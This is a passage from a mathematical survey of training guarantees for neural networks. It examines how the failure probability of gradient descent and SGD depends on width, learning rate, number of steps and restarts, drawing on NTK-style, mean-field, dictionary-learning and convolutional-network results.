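Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the required width by a million under the first condition and by about 3.4 under the second. If the second condition had only a single logarithm, its factor would be 1.5. The constants affect the widths but not these ratios. The widths in both columns are far larger than those of any real network.

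The conditions also bound the failure probability δ at a given width m. Under the first condition, the bound falls in proportion to the cube root of 1/m, so doubling the width lowers a 10% bound only to 7.9%. Under the second, it falls exponentially in the cube root of m, and the same doubling lowers a 10% bound to 0.9%.

Both theorems describe the same training procedure, so its true failure probability satisfies whichever bound is smaller. The factor δ⁻³ therefore comes from the proof's two uses of Markov's inequality, not from gradient descent itself. The better bound also improves the bound on the expected error of clipped predictions, because the term 4C²δ from the previous section, which longer training cannot reduce, now falls quickly as the width grows.

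In their 2018 paper, Du and colleagues trained networks of several widths for 100 epochs of gradient descent on 1,000 inputs drawn from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with random Gaussian targets. In wider networks, the loss fell faster, fewer neurons switched, and the neuron that moved farthest moved less. These results support the mechanism in the proof. But the experiments did not measure how often runs from different starting weights fail, so they are not evidence for any particular power of δ.

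### Pairing the neurons

Most later improvements concern n and λ₀. Song and Yang reduce the power of n further for well-spread inputs. They treat the Gram matrix as an average of m independent random matrices, one per neuron, and apply a matrix version of Bernstein's inequality. If each matrix stays within a constant distance of their mean, and the inner products between different inputs are at most of order 1/√n, a width of order n² ln³(n/δ)/λ₀⁴ is enough.

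In *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022) obtain a width bound of n² for arbitrary inputs by changing the starting weights. They pair each neuron with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign, as Nitanda and Suzuki did, so the network's initial output is zero. The initial error E is then the sum of the squared targets, so the proof needs no probability bound for it.

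The pairing also makes it possible to drop the factor 1/√m in front of the network. Each neuron then has a larger effect on the output, so it has to move a distance of order n/(λ₀m) instead of n/(λ₀√m). Keeping this distance below a radius of order λ₀/n requires a width of order n²/λ₀². Without the pairing, dropping the factor would not help, because the initial output would be of order √m and the neurons would have to move farther to correct it.

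For n = 1,000 and λ₀ = 1/2, n²/λ₀² is 4 million, while n⁴/λ₀⁴ is 16 trillion. The change in initialisation therefore reduces the required width by far more than any realistic change in δ would increase it under a logarithmic bound.

### How narrow can the network be?

A network can reach zero training loss only if it can represent the targets. Munteanu and colleagues note that, for the worst inputs, this takes a width of at least order n. For example, suppose all the inputs lie on the unit circle in one plane. Fitting n arbitrary targets then takes about n bends in the output around the circle, and each neuron adds at most two, so the network needs at least about n/2 neurons. Song and Yang list as an open problem whether a width of n times a power of ln(n/δ) is enough for ReLU networks, ignoring data-dependent factors such as λ₀. For networks with linear activations, they cite a proof that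 a width proportional to n is enough.

For classification with the logistic loss, the margin γ replaces λ₀. It measures how clearly the network's gradients at random starting weights separate the two classes. Munteanu and colleagues prove that a width of order γ⁻² log n is enough and that a width of at least order γ⁻¹ is necessary. For proofs that rely on this separation at the starting weights, they raise the lower bound to order γ⁻¹ log n.

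These lower bounds describe how the width must grow with the number of examples or the margin. A short calculation shows that it must also grow with ln(1/δ). Take the network of Du and colleagues with a single training input of length one and a positive target. A neuron can raise the output only if it is active on that input and has a positive output weight, which happens with probability 1/4. If there is no such neuron, every active neuron has a negative output weight. Gradient descent shrinks the contributions of these neurons until they all switch off, and the output then stays at zero forever. Training therefore fails with probability at least

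$$\left(\tfrac34\right)^m$$

for every learning rate. Any theorem that covers this case must require a width of at least about 3.5 ln(1/δ), which is 17 neurons for δ = 1% and 49 for one in a million.

The calculation extends to n orthogonal inputs because an update for one input does not change any neuron's weighted sum on the others. If no target is zero and η is at most 1, training succeeds exactly when every input has at least one active neuron whose output weight has the same sign as the target. By the union bound, the failure probability is at most n(3/4)ᵐ. With 1,000 orthogonal inputs, 33 neurons are enough for δ = 0.1 and 49 for δ = 0.001.

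The general theorems require at least 10¹⁶ neurons for the same data if their constants are 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair because these theorems also guarantee a rate of convergence that does not depend on the width. With 33 neurons, an input may have only one active neuron and train slowly. Orthogonal inputs are also the easiest case. Even so, the gap suggests that the logarithmic dependence on δ is roughly right, while the powers of n in front of it come mostly from the method of proof.

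### A failure bound with explicit numbers

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, give a failure bound that has no hidden constants. They study a two-layer ReLU network that learns a linear function of d Gaussian inputs. SGD trains both layers from very small starting weights, using one example at a time from a fixed training set. The theorem guarantees a small population risk after a stated number of steps, and the failure probability is at most

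$$\delta + 2e^{-m/8} + m\left(\tfrac54\right)^{-(d-1)/2}.$$

The δ covers an unlucky training set or an unlucky order of examples. The other two terms concern the initialisation.

The term 2e^(−m/8) bounds the probability that fewer than a quarter of the neurons start with one of the two output signs. The two-neuron networks of Tinaz and colleagues fail half the time because their output weights have a 50% chance of sharing a sign. With m neurons, the chance that all the signs agree is 2^(1−m), or 0.2% for ten neurons. The theorem requires more than one neuron of each sign, but by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of an unbalanced draw still falls exponentially with width.

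The last term grows with width. During training, each neuron turns towards the target direction or its opposite, depending on its output sign. The theorem requires every neuron to start within 120 degrees of the direction it will turn to. Each neuron violates this condition with probability at most (5/4)^(−(d−1)/2), and the union bound multiplies this bound by m.

The table shows the two initialisation terms for d = 90.

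| Width m | Output signs | Starting directions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 27.1% | 0.08% | 27.1% |
| 48 | 0.50% | 0.23% | 0.73% |
| 68 | 0.04% | 0.33% | 0.37% |
| 1,000 | 0.00% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 20,600 | 0.00% | 100% | No guarantee |

A width of 48 is enough to bring the sum below 1%, and the bound is lowest at a width of about 68. The input dimension must grow in proportion to ln m to keep the bound small in wider networks.

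The increase at large widths does not show that wide networks fail more often, though some results in a later section do. This is partly because the estimate for a single neuron is loose. In 90 dimensions, the formula bounds the chance that a neuron starts more than 120 degrees away at about 5 in 100,000, but the true chance is about 2 in 10 million. At a width of 20,600, where the bound becomes useless, the chance that at least one neuron violates the condition is therefore only about 0.5%. The condition is also sufficient for the proof, but training may succeed without it.

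The paper's experiments also support this. Tsikouras and colleagues ran 20 trials at each of the widths 4, 16 and 64 in 20 dimensions, where the formula for the failure probability gives more than 100% at every width. In all 60 runs, the neurons aligned with their target directions before the network fitted the function. Sixty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of a few percent.

### Deep networks

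In a deeper network, the gradient has a part for each layer, so the Gram matrix is the sum of one matrix per layer. None of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, so a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of any one of them also holds for the sum. Du and colleagues pointed this out in 2018 and conjectured that their argument would extend to deep networks.

Tsipory and colleagues prove a strong version of the first step, for networks of constant depth with smooth activation functions. Let λ₁ be the smallest eigenvalue of the expected matrix of inner products between the activations of one first-layer neuron on each pair of inputs. At the starting weights, the smallest eigenvalue of the full Gram matrix is at least a constant times mλ₁, except with probability at most

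$$\exp\left(-c\,\frac{m\lambda_1}{n\ln(n/\lambda_1)}\right).$$

The factor m appears because the output is not divided by √m. Ignoring logarithms of n, this step needs a width of order (n/λ₁) ln(1/δ), even in a deep network. This improves on a result by Banerjee and colleagues, in which the failure probability falls only as a power of the width.

For their purpose, this difference is decisive. They add Gaussian noise during training, which carries the weights away from their starting point, so they cannot use a small ball around it. Instead they prove that an event with probability δ at the start has a probability of at most about

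$$\delta^{1/\beta}$$

at any later time, where β is larger when the noise is weaker, and constants are omitted. With β = 100, an event that has probability one in a million at the start could have probability 87% later. To keep the later probability below 1%, the initial one must be below 10⁻²⁰⁰. A failure probability that falls exponentially with width can reach this level at β times the width, but one that falls like a power of the width would need an astronomically wide network.

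In their bound on the expected loss, the failure probability becomes part of the level at which the bound stops falling. For a two-layer network with standard scaling, that level is roughly

$$\beta\exp\left(-c\,\frac{m}{\beta n\ln n}\right) + \frac{n}{\beta}$$

when λ₁ is a constant. The first term comes from draws and moments with a poor Gram matrix, and the second from the noise itself. Making both small takes β of at least order n and a width of at least order n², up to logarithms. In deep networks the noise term is n²/β, and the required width rises to order n³. Tsipory and colleagues report that earlier proofs for training without noise need only n^(5/3) for two-layer networks and n² for deep ones. The advantage of their approach is that the weights do not have to stay near their starting values.

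They also give a probability bound for two-layer networks in which the noise stops after a set time and ordinary gradient flow takes over. The loss then tends to zero except with probability at most 2/K plus an exponentially small term, where K can be of order √n/d at a width of order n². For larger K, the expected loss must be lower when the noise stops. If β grows in proportion to the width m, K can grow like m^2.5 under their condition for a fixed training set, again up to logarithms. Cutting the 2/K term by a factor of ten then takes about 2.5 times the width. This is a larger increase than a logarithmic dependence would require, but far smaller than the factor of 1,000 in the 2018 theorem.

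## How the learning rate and the number of steps affect the failure probability

In the theorem of Du and colleagues, δ affects the required width but not the learning rate η, which is of order λ₀/n². Gradient descent is deterministic after the initial draw, so η only has to be small enough to prevent overshooting from a good start. In the two-valley example, η also determined which starts were good. With SGD, each step adds noise that can move the weights out of a good region even from a good start. A smaller learning rate limits how far the noise can move them, so theorems about SGD often make η depend on δ.

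Suppose a single weight starts in the middle of a flat stretch of the loss extending a distance R in each direction. The true gradient is zero there, so only the gradient noise, with variance σ², moves the weight. After k steps, its displacement has standard deviation ησ√k. For a fixed training time T = ηk, this equals σ√(ηT), so a smaller learning rate reduces the typical displacement even though it takes more steps. Averaging the gradient over b examples has the same effect as dividing η by b and uses the same number of gradient evaluations.

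The tails of the noise determine how small η must be. If only the variance is known, Kolmogorov's inequality shows that the chance of leaving the stretch at any time during training is at most σ²ηT/R², so η must be proportional to δ. For Gaussian noise the bound is 2exp(−R²/(2σ²ηT)), and η only has to shrink in proportion to 1/ln(2/δ). The table shows the learning rates that these bounds permit when R, σ and T equal 1.

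| Failure probability δ | Learning rate, using only the variance | Learning rate, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.094 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.066 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 0.034 |

### A network as a distribution of neurons

In the network of Du and colleagues, each neuron moves only a distance of order 1/√m. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, study a scaling in which neurons move much farther. Their network averages its neurons,

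$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\varphi(x;w_r),$$

where φ is the activation function. SGD uses each example once, and the update leaves out the factor 1/m, so that a neuron's speed does not shrink with the width.

The output depends only on how the neurons are distributed, meaning what fraction of them have weights in each region. As m grows and η shrinks, this distribution approaches a deterministic one, ρₜ, where t = ηk. It starts as the distribution of the initial draw and follows the differential equation

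$$\partial_t\rho_t=2\,\nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big),\qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta').$$

Here θ = (a, w) contains the weights of one neuron. Under this equation, every neuron moves downhill on the landscape Ψ. V is low for a neuron whose output correlates with the target, and U is high for two neurons with similar outputs. The landscape changes as the neurons move, but the others affect each neuron only through their average. Physicists call such a description a mean-field theory.

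Mei and colleagues bound the gap between the population risk of the real network, Rₘ, and the risk R(ρₜ) of the infinitely wide one. In the first part of their theorem the output weights are bounded and stay fixed during training. The activation function and the targets are also bounded, which excludes the ordinary ReLU, and some averages over the data must vary smoothly with the weights. Let D be the number of weights per neuron. With probability at least 1 − exp(−z²), over the starting weights and the examples together,

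$$\max_{k\le T/\eta}\big|R_m(k)-R(\rho_{\eta k})\big|\le Ke^{KT}\left[\frac{\sqrt{\ln m}+z}{\sqrt m}+\big(\sqrt{D+\ln m}+z\big)\sqrt\eta\right].$$

The constant K depends only on the bounds in the assumptions.

The proof goes from SGD to the differential equation through a chain of intermediate processes. Replacing SGD with gradient descent on the population risk, and then with continuous-time descent, introduces the term with √η, which has the same origin as σ√(ηT) in the flat example. Replacing the landscape of m neurons with that of infinitely many introduces the term with 1/√m. The factor exp(KT) appears because a small displacement of the neurons changes the landscape, which can displace them further.

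### The width and learning rate for a given δ

Setting δ = exp(−z²) gives z = √ln(1/δ). To keep the gap below g, it is enough to make each of the two terms at most g/2, which means

$$m\ge\left(\frac{2Ke^{KT}}{g}\right)^2\left(\sqrt{\ln m}+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right)^2,\qquad
\eta\le\left(\frac{g}{2Ke^{KT}}\right)^2\left(\sqrt{D+\ln m}+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right)^{-2}.$$

The requirements below are for K = T = 1, D = 100 and g = 0.1. The number of steps equals the number of examples because SGD uses each example once.

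| Failure probability δ | Width m | Learning rate η | Steps T/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69,700 | 2.3·10⁻⁶ | 430,000 |
| 0.001 | 107,500 | 1.9·10⁻⁶ | 514,000 |
| One in a million | 152,000 | 1.7·10⁻⁶ | 604,000 |

Lowering the failure probability δ from 0.1 to 0.001 requires 54% more neurons, a 16% lower learning rate and 20% more steps. The required width does not depend on D, whereas an earlier mean-field theorem required the number of neurons to be much larger than D. The learning rate must still be well below 1/D.

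In this calculation, η depends on δ only because the target gap g is fixed. The theorem holds for any η, and for a given network and learning rate it holds for every z at once. Integrating the bound over δ therefore shows that the mean of the largest gap is at most the same expression with z replaced by √π/2, or about 0.89.

### From a small gap to a small risk

The theorem shows that the real network's risk is close to the infinite-width risk, but both could stay high, so it does not by itself prove that training succeeds. Proving convergence requires a separate argument that the infinite-width risk comes within ε/2 of the minimum by some time T. With g = ε/2, the real network's risk then comes within ε of the minimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

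The time T does not depend on δ, because the infinite-width evolution is deterministic, but it does depend on ε. The required width grows at least like exp(2KT), so raising T from 1 to 10 increases the table's 69,700 neurons to about 9.5 trillion. If the infinite-width risk falls exponentially, T is proportional to ln(1/ε) and the width is a power of 1/ε. If the risk falls only like 1/t, the width is exponential in 1/ε. Reducing ε can therefore require far more additional neurons than reducing δ. Mei and colleagues note that existing proofs of global convergence in this setting generally do not give useful bounds on the width.

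Both steps can be completed for one classification problem. The inputs come from two equally likely Gaussian distributions with mean zero that differ only in their variance along an unknown subspace. The dimension of the subspace is a fixed fraction of the input dimension d, and the activation function is a capped ReLU. For any ε and δ, there are constants T and C such that, when d is large enough, C neurons and a learning rate η of at most 1/(Cd) are enough to keep the risk within ε of the minimum at every step from T/η to 10T/η, with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant C depends on δ, but T does not. The number of neurons does not grow with d, and the number of examples grows only in proportion to d.

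### Training both layers and deeper networks

When SGD also trains the output weights, the factor exp(KT) becomes exp(KT³), and the theorem requires

$$\eta\le\frac{1}{K_0\,(D+\ln m+\ln(1/\delta))\,e^{K_0T^3}}.$$

This learning rate truly depends on δ. Any fixed η satisfies the condition only for δ above some threshold, so we can no longer integrate the bound over all δ.

Mei and colleagues also treat SGD with added Gaussian noise. If only the hidden weights are trained, the bound barely changes. If both layers are trained, it contains the factor

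$$\exp\left(e^{KT}\big(\sqrt{\ln m}+\ln\tfrac1\delta\big)\right),$$

which is proportional to 1/δ raised to the power exp(KT). For K = T = 1, a tenfold cut in δ then multiplies the required width by more than 270,000. The difficulty is that the added noise can make the output weights arbitrarily large, so the proof has no certain bound on them.

Nguyen and Pham (2021), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, extend the mean-field comparison to networks with any number of layers L. If all hidden layers have width m, the root-mean-square difference between the real weights and their infinite-width counterparts is at most

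$$K\left(m^{-c_1}+\eta^{c_1}\right)\sqrt{\ln\left(\frac{m^2}{\delta}+e\right)}$$

up to time T, except with probability at most

$$2\delta+KLm\exp(-Km^{c_2}).$$

The exponent c₁ is below 1/2 and c₂ is below 1/52. The dependence on δ is again logarithmic, but the last term depends only on the network, so accepting a larger difference does not reduce it. With three layers, all constants equal to 1, and c₂ at its upper limit, this term falls below 1% only at widths above about 10¹²⁹. The theorem is therefore informative about the limit of infinite width but not about any real network. Nguyen and Pham separately prove convergence to a global minimum under further assumptions.

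### Leaving the region around a set of minima

Mean-field bounds cover the whole run from its random start. Other theorems assume that SGD is already near a minimum and bound the probability that noise makes it leave that neighbourhood.

In a neural network, the minima usually form continuous sets. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's hidden weights and halving its output weight leaves the network's output unchanged. Fehrman, Gess and Jentzen, in *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions*, assume that part of the set of global minima is a smooth curve or surface, like the floor of a valley, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to it. The loss need not be convex, and the gradient noise only needs a finite variance in every bounded region.

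At step k the learning rate is r/k^q, with q between 2/3 and 1, and each gradient is an average over b examples. From any start close enough to the valley floor,

$$\Pr(L_k\ge\varepsilon)\le c\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2k^q}+\frac{k^{1-q}}{\sqrt b}+r\right).$$

The first term covers runs that stay near the floor but have not yet converged. The second covers runs that noise pushes out of the region, and the third covers runs that overshoot the floor because the learning rate is too large.

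The proof treats motion across the valley and along it separately. For motion across the valley, it controls the run up to a distance h from the floor. A run within h/2 of the floor can leave this region at step k only if the noise exceeds a level proportional to k^q, which has a chance of order 1/(bk^{2q}). A run farther out can leave with noise of a fixed size, which has a chance of order 1/b, but the chance of being that far out is of order 1/k^q, so the combined chance is of order 1/(bk^q). Adding the chances for both cases over k steps gives a total of order k^{1−q}/b.

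There is no slope along the valley to bring the weights back, so the proof bounds the sum of the expected step lengths by a constant times r(1 + k^{1−q}/√b) and applies Markov's inequality. If the set of minima is bounded and has no edge, like a closed loop, SGD cannot escape along it, so this part of the argument is unnecessary and q can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Lowering δ for a single run takes a lot of computation. Suppose that q = 3/4, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, and that each of the three terms is at most δ/3.

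| Failure probability δ | Steps | Batch size | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 3% | 215,000 | 4.6 million | 1 trillion |

Even these figures are too optimistic. The theorem's constant c does not depend on r, which cannot be correct for very small r, because the weights would hardly move in k steps and the loss could not fall. In the proof, the distance from the floor shrinks by a factor of about 1 − λr/(2k^q) per step, where λ > 0 depends on the curvature. The number of steps must therefore grow at least as fast as r^(−1/(1 − q)) as r shrinks. With q = 3/4, making r ten times smaller requires 10,000 times as many steps. Fehrman and colleagues avoid needing so many steps by allowing each run a moderate chance of failure and using restarts, which the next section covers.

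In another respect, the bound is probably too pessimistic, because it adds up step lengths as if the noise always pushed in the same direction along the valley. If the noise's effects cancel as in the flat example, the variance of the total displacement is of order r²/b times the sum of 1/j^{2q} over all steps j. This sum stays bounded as the number of steps grows because 2q exceeds 1.

For some losses that satisfy the assumptions of Fehrman and colleagues, the probability that a run eventually leaves the region is less than one, although they also remark that it is always one. An and Lu cite a proof that if the gradient near a minimum always points sufficiently away from that minimum, SGD with similar decaying learning rates has a positive probability of staying nearby forever.

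### Noise that fades as the loss falls

When the gradient noise vanishes at the minimum, as in the interpolation regime, a constant learning rate can work. An and Lu's extension of Chatterjee's theorem covers this case. Let S be the smoothness constant, let α be the steepness of the loss in the ball, and let σL bound the variance of the noise when the loss is L. The learning rate can be any value up to

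$$\min\left\{\frac1\alpha,\;\frac{\alpha}{4S(2S+\sigma)}\right\},$$

which does not contain δ. The failure probability depends on the starting loss L₀ instead.

To leave the good region, SGD must either jump across the outer shell of the ball, which has thickness 1, or land in the shell, where the loss is at least some level M₀. While the run stays inside, the mean loss falls by a factor of at most 1 − ηα/2 per step. The expected length of a step is proportional to η times the square root of the mean loss. Adding the chances of both kinds of exit over all steps gives a failure probability of at most

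$$\frac{4(\sqrt{2S}+\sqrt\sigma)}{\alpha}\sqrt{L_0}+\frac{2L_0}{\eta\alpha M_0}.$$

An and Lu write L₀ instead of √L₀ in the first term. This appears to be a mistake, because their own estimate of the step length gives √L₀. With √L₀, reducing δ tenfold requires a starting loss about 100 times smaller.

A smaller learning rate does not lower this bound. The learning rate η cancels in the first term, because the steps get shorter but the loss falls proportionally more slowly. The second term grows as η shrinks, because the sum covers more steps. This growth is avoidable because, as long as the run stays in the ball, the expected loss after the next step is at most the current loss. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with this property has probability at most L₀/M₀ of ever reaching M₀. The bound L₀/M₀ replaces the second term and does not depend on η.

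The first term is loose too. When σ = 0 the run is deterministic, yet the bound still allows some chance of failure.

This proof relies on the noise fading with the loss. If the noise only has bounded variance and the learning rate decays like 1/k^q, the bounds on the chance of leaving the ball at each step no longer have a finite sum. An and Lu give an example in which SGD leaves the ball with probability one, but they rotate every noise vector to point in the same direction as the first. After the first step, the noise pushes steadily in one direction instead of averaging to zero given the past, so the example does not show what happens with ordinary unbiased gradients.

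Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, obtain a guarantee that does not require a small starting loss, but their learning rate does depend on δ. They use the squared error and draw one of the n training examples at random for each step. Let E be the sum of squared errors at the start, let λ and Λ be lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, and let B be an upper bound on the length of the output's gradient on any one example. These bounds must hold in a ball around the starting weights with radius

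$$R=\nu\sqrt{E/\lambda},$$

where ν is at least 3. If the gradients also vary little within the ball, and η is at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{\nu\Lambda B^2},$$

then SGD never leaves the ball with probability at least

$$1-\frac4\nu\left(\frac\Lambda\lambda\right)^{1/(2p)},$$

where p is the number of weights. In a large model the last factor is almost 1. With Λ/λ = 10,000 and 10,000 weights, for example, it is 1.0005.

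The guarantee therefore needs ν to be about 4/δ. Making δ ten times smaller requires a ball with ten times the radius, a learning rate ten times smaller and ten times as many steps. A similar theorem for full-batch gradient descent uses a ball of radius 4√(E/λ) and does not involve δ. At δ = 1%, the radius for SGD is 100 times larger. A larger ball can also require a wider network. In a wide network with a smooth activation function, the gradients change by an amount proportional to the distance moved divided by √m, so keeping them nearly constant over a ball with 100 times the radius takes about 10,000 times as many neurons.

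The proof still improves on adding up the lengths of the steps, which would bound the expected length of the path by about 4B√(nE)/λ. Since B is at least √λ, Markov's inequality would then require a ball at least √n times larger, or 100 times larger for 10,000 examples. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi instead follow a function that combines the error with the average distance from the current weights to many points near the start. This lets them use the cancellation in the noise. The distance to a single point has a kink at that point, which averaging over many points smooths out.

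They note that Azuma's inequality, applied to the logarithm of the error, would show that SGD stays in the ball with very high probability. But this would require a very small learning rate, so that many steps fit into the ball before the concentration takes effect. Their argument permits steps so large that, for a fixed ν and a well-conditioned Gram matrix, n steps of SGD reduce the error about as much as one full-batch step, but the failure probability falls only like 1/ν. Like An and Lu's bound, their bound on the mean error counts only runs in the good event.

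### Trading iterations for probability

In some problems, gradient descent eventually reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point, but it takes very long from a few of them. The failure probability then depends on the number of steps, even without minibatch noise.

Gilboa, Buchanan and Wright (2018), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent*, prove such a result for dictionary learning, the task of writing data as combinations of a few basic patterns. They assume perpendicular patterns, which reduces the task to minimising a function on the unit sphere. In a simplified version, the function is

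$$\sum_{i=1}^d \mu\ln\cosh(q_i/\mu),$$

a smooth approximation to the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates qᵢ. For small μ, its only local minima are the 2d points where one coordinate is ±1 and the rest are zero, and all of these are global minima. It also has a number of saddle points that grows exponentially with d.

Runs are slow when they start near the set of points that flow into a saddle, which happens when two or more coordinates tie for the largest size. Let ζ be the ratio of the largest coordinate to the second largest, minus 1. A uniformly random start has ζ below ζ₀ with probability at most 2ζ₀ ln d. During training ζ grows by a constant factor per step, because the loss curves downwards in the direction that leads away from the tie. Gradient descent therefore comes within a distance s of a minimum, measured by the largest coordinate difference, in fewer than

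$$\frac C\eta\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{s^2}+\ln\frac{2\ln d}{\delta}\right)$$

steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The learning rate does not depend on δ.

With d = 100 and s = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 1,007 for δ = 1% and 1,016 for δ = one in a million, so the smaller failure probability requires less than 1% more steps. Since the same algorithm satisfies the bound for every δ, integrating the bound over δ also gives a finite bound on the mean number of steps.

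Because of the downward curvature, lowering the failure probability takes few extra steps, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a weight starts uniformly between −1 and 1 and must reach ±1 by gradient flow. If the loss is −w²/2, a weight that starts at distance u from 0 takes time ln(1/u). If the loss is −w⁴/4, which is flatter near 0, it takes (1/u² − 1)/2. In both cases, the weight starts within δ of 0 with probability δ.

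| Failure probability δ | Time needed, loss −w²/2 | Time needed, loss −w⁴/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 500,000 |

The mean time is 1 for the first loss and infinite for the second. The two-valley loss behaves like the first near its local maximum.

Gradient descent from a random start is also more likely to be slow if the loss curves upwards around the set of points that flow into a saddle, because nearby runs first move closer to this set. Gilboa and colleagues cite functions on which gradient descent from a random start is inefficient even though every saddle has a direction of downward curvature.

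For dictionary learning from actual data, the number of steps still grows only with ln(1/δ). However, the smoothing parameter μ must shrink at least in proportion to √ζ₀, so a smaller δ can require a different loss function. A smaller δ also requires more data, because the error in the gradient computed from the samples must be at most proportional to ζ₀. This is because the slope that drives a run away from a tie is proportional to ζ.

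## Guarantees that hold for only a fraction of starting points, and restarts

The theorems so far allow a smaller failure probability δ if the network is wider, the learning rate is lower or training runs for more steps. For some networks of fixed size, a lower learning rate or more steps can't reduce δ because a fixed share of the starting points leads to a bad local minimum. A theorem can then guarantee success only with some probability p, such as 1/4, and the user has to reduce the risk of failure by training again from new random weights.

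### A convolutional network with two outcomes

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, analyse a convolutional network, which applies the same weights to different parts of its input. The input consists of k patches Z₁, …, Z_k, each containing p independent Gaussian numbers (in this example only, k and p have these meanings). The network computes

$$f(Z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,\frac{\max(0,\;Z_i\cdot v)}{\|v\|}.$$

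All patches share the vector v, and only its direction matters. The targets come from a "teacher" network of the same form with fixed weights v* and a*, where v* has length one. Gradient descent minimises the population risk, so the starting weights are the only source of randomness.

Each update turns v towards v* if the inner product a·a* is positive and away from v* if it is negative. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate therefore finds the true weights if three conditions hold at the start:

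- The angle φ between v and v* is below 90 degrees.
- The inner product a·a* is positive.
- The sum of the entries of a is no larger in size than the sum of the entries of a*.

The proof shows that these conditions, once true, stay true at every step.

In the random start, v is uniform on the unit sphere and a is uniform in a ball small enough to guarantee the condition on the sums. The other two conditions depend only on signs. Changing the sign of v or a does not change the distribution, so the starts (v, a), (v, −a), (−v, a) and (−v, −a) are equally likely. Exactly one of them satisfies both sign conditions, so Du, Lee and colleagues obtain a success probability of at least 1/4. The permitted learning rate shrinks as φ approaches 90 degrees or a·a* approaches zero, so any single learning rate covers slightly less than a quarter of the starts.

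If the entries of a* nearly cancel when added, starting with both signs wrong usually leads to a bad local minimum, where v points in the direction exactly opposite to v*. A single run then ends there with probability at least about 1/4. The theorems do not cover starts with only one sign wrong.

When the entries of a* sum to exactly zero, the outcome probabilities can be calculated exactly. The ball for a then has radius zero, so a starts at zero, and the first update sets it to

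$$a=\frac{\eta}{2\pi}\,\big(g(\varphi)-1\big)\,a^*,\qquad g(\varphi)=(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi.$$

The sign of a·a* now depends only on v, since g(φ) is above 1 exactly when φ is below 90 degrees. For small learning rates, each outcome has probability 1/2. The loss at the bad minimum is about 0.133‖a*‖², not much better than the 0.170‖a*‖² of a network that always outputs zero.

Du, Lee and colleagues also measured success rates over 5,000 random starts per setting, with p = 6. The rates ranged from 0.50 to 1, rising with the ratio of (Σaᵢ*)² to ‖a*‖² and falling with the number of patches k. The paper leaves the exact relationship open, but the reported rates are nearly the same for settings with the same value of the ratio divided by k, which is the squared cosine of the angle between a* and the all-ones vector.

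| Squared cosine | Values of k | Measured success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 to 100 | 0.50 in every case |
| 0.04 | 25, 100 | 0.55, 0.57 |
| 0.11 | 36, 81 | 0.66, 0.66 |
| 0.16 | 25, 100 | 0.73, 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 36, 64, 100 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 |

The gradient formula also explains why the success rate reaches 1. At the point where v is opposite to v*, the product a·a* is negative only if the squared cosine is below 1/π + (π − 1)/(πk), which is about 0.35 for k = 25. Above that threshold, updates turn v away from this direction, so the point no longer attracts runs. All seven reported settings above the threshold have a success rate of 1.

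### Smaller and unknown fractions

Chatterjee proves convergence with positive probability for a deep network with Gaussian starting weights. The proof covers only starts where every weight after the first layer lies between 2M and 3M, for some sufficiently large M, and the vector of first-layer weights has length at most M. For any M, a Gaussian weight with mean zero falls between 2M and 3M with probability at most 9.7%. A network with two hidden layers of five neurons each has 30 weights after the first layer, so the guaranteed probability is below 10⁻³⁰. With ten neurons per layer, it is below 10⁻¹¹¹.

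In Chatterjee's experiments, however, Gaussian starts did better with ten neurons per layer than with five. The proof's tiny probabilities are therefore not estimates of how often training succeeds. Chatterjee notes that repeated trials must eventually succeed, but based on this bound alone, that could take more than 10³⁰ runs.

The guaranteed fraction can also be a constant of unknown size. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent*, train a single ReLU neuron with a bias, a trainable constant added to its weighted sum. The targets may be arbitrary, so even the best neuron may have a positive loss, OPT. With Gaussian inputs and a bias that starts at zero, the theorem has the form

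$$\Pr\left(\min_{k\le K} L(w_k)\le C\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon\right)\ge p,$$

where L is the population loss itself and K is polynomial in the input dimension and 1/ε. The probability p depends on the permitted sizes of the best neuron's weights and bias, but not on the dimension or ε. The paper's abstract says "with high probability", while the theorem gives only an unspecified constant p above zero. Even a successful run is only within a constant factor of the best loss, and the guarantee covers one of the first K sets of weights, not necessarily the last.

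### Convergence from almost every start

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, prove a guarantee that holds with probability 1. The teacher is the sum of two ReLU neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and form an angle of at most 90 degrees. The trained network is also a sum of two ReLU neurons. Its output weights are fixed at 1, so it cannot start with the mismatched signs that stop the two-neuron networks of Tinaz and colleagues.

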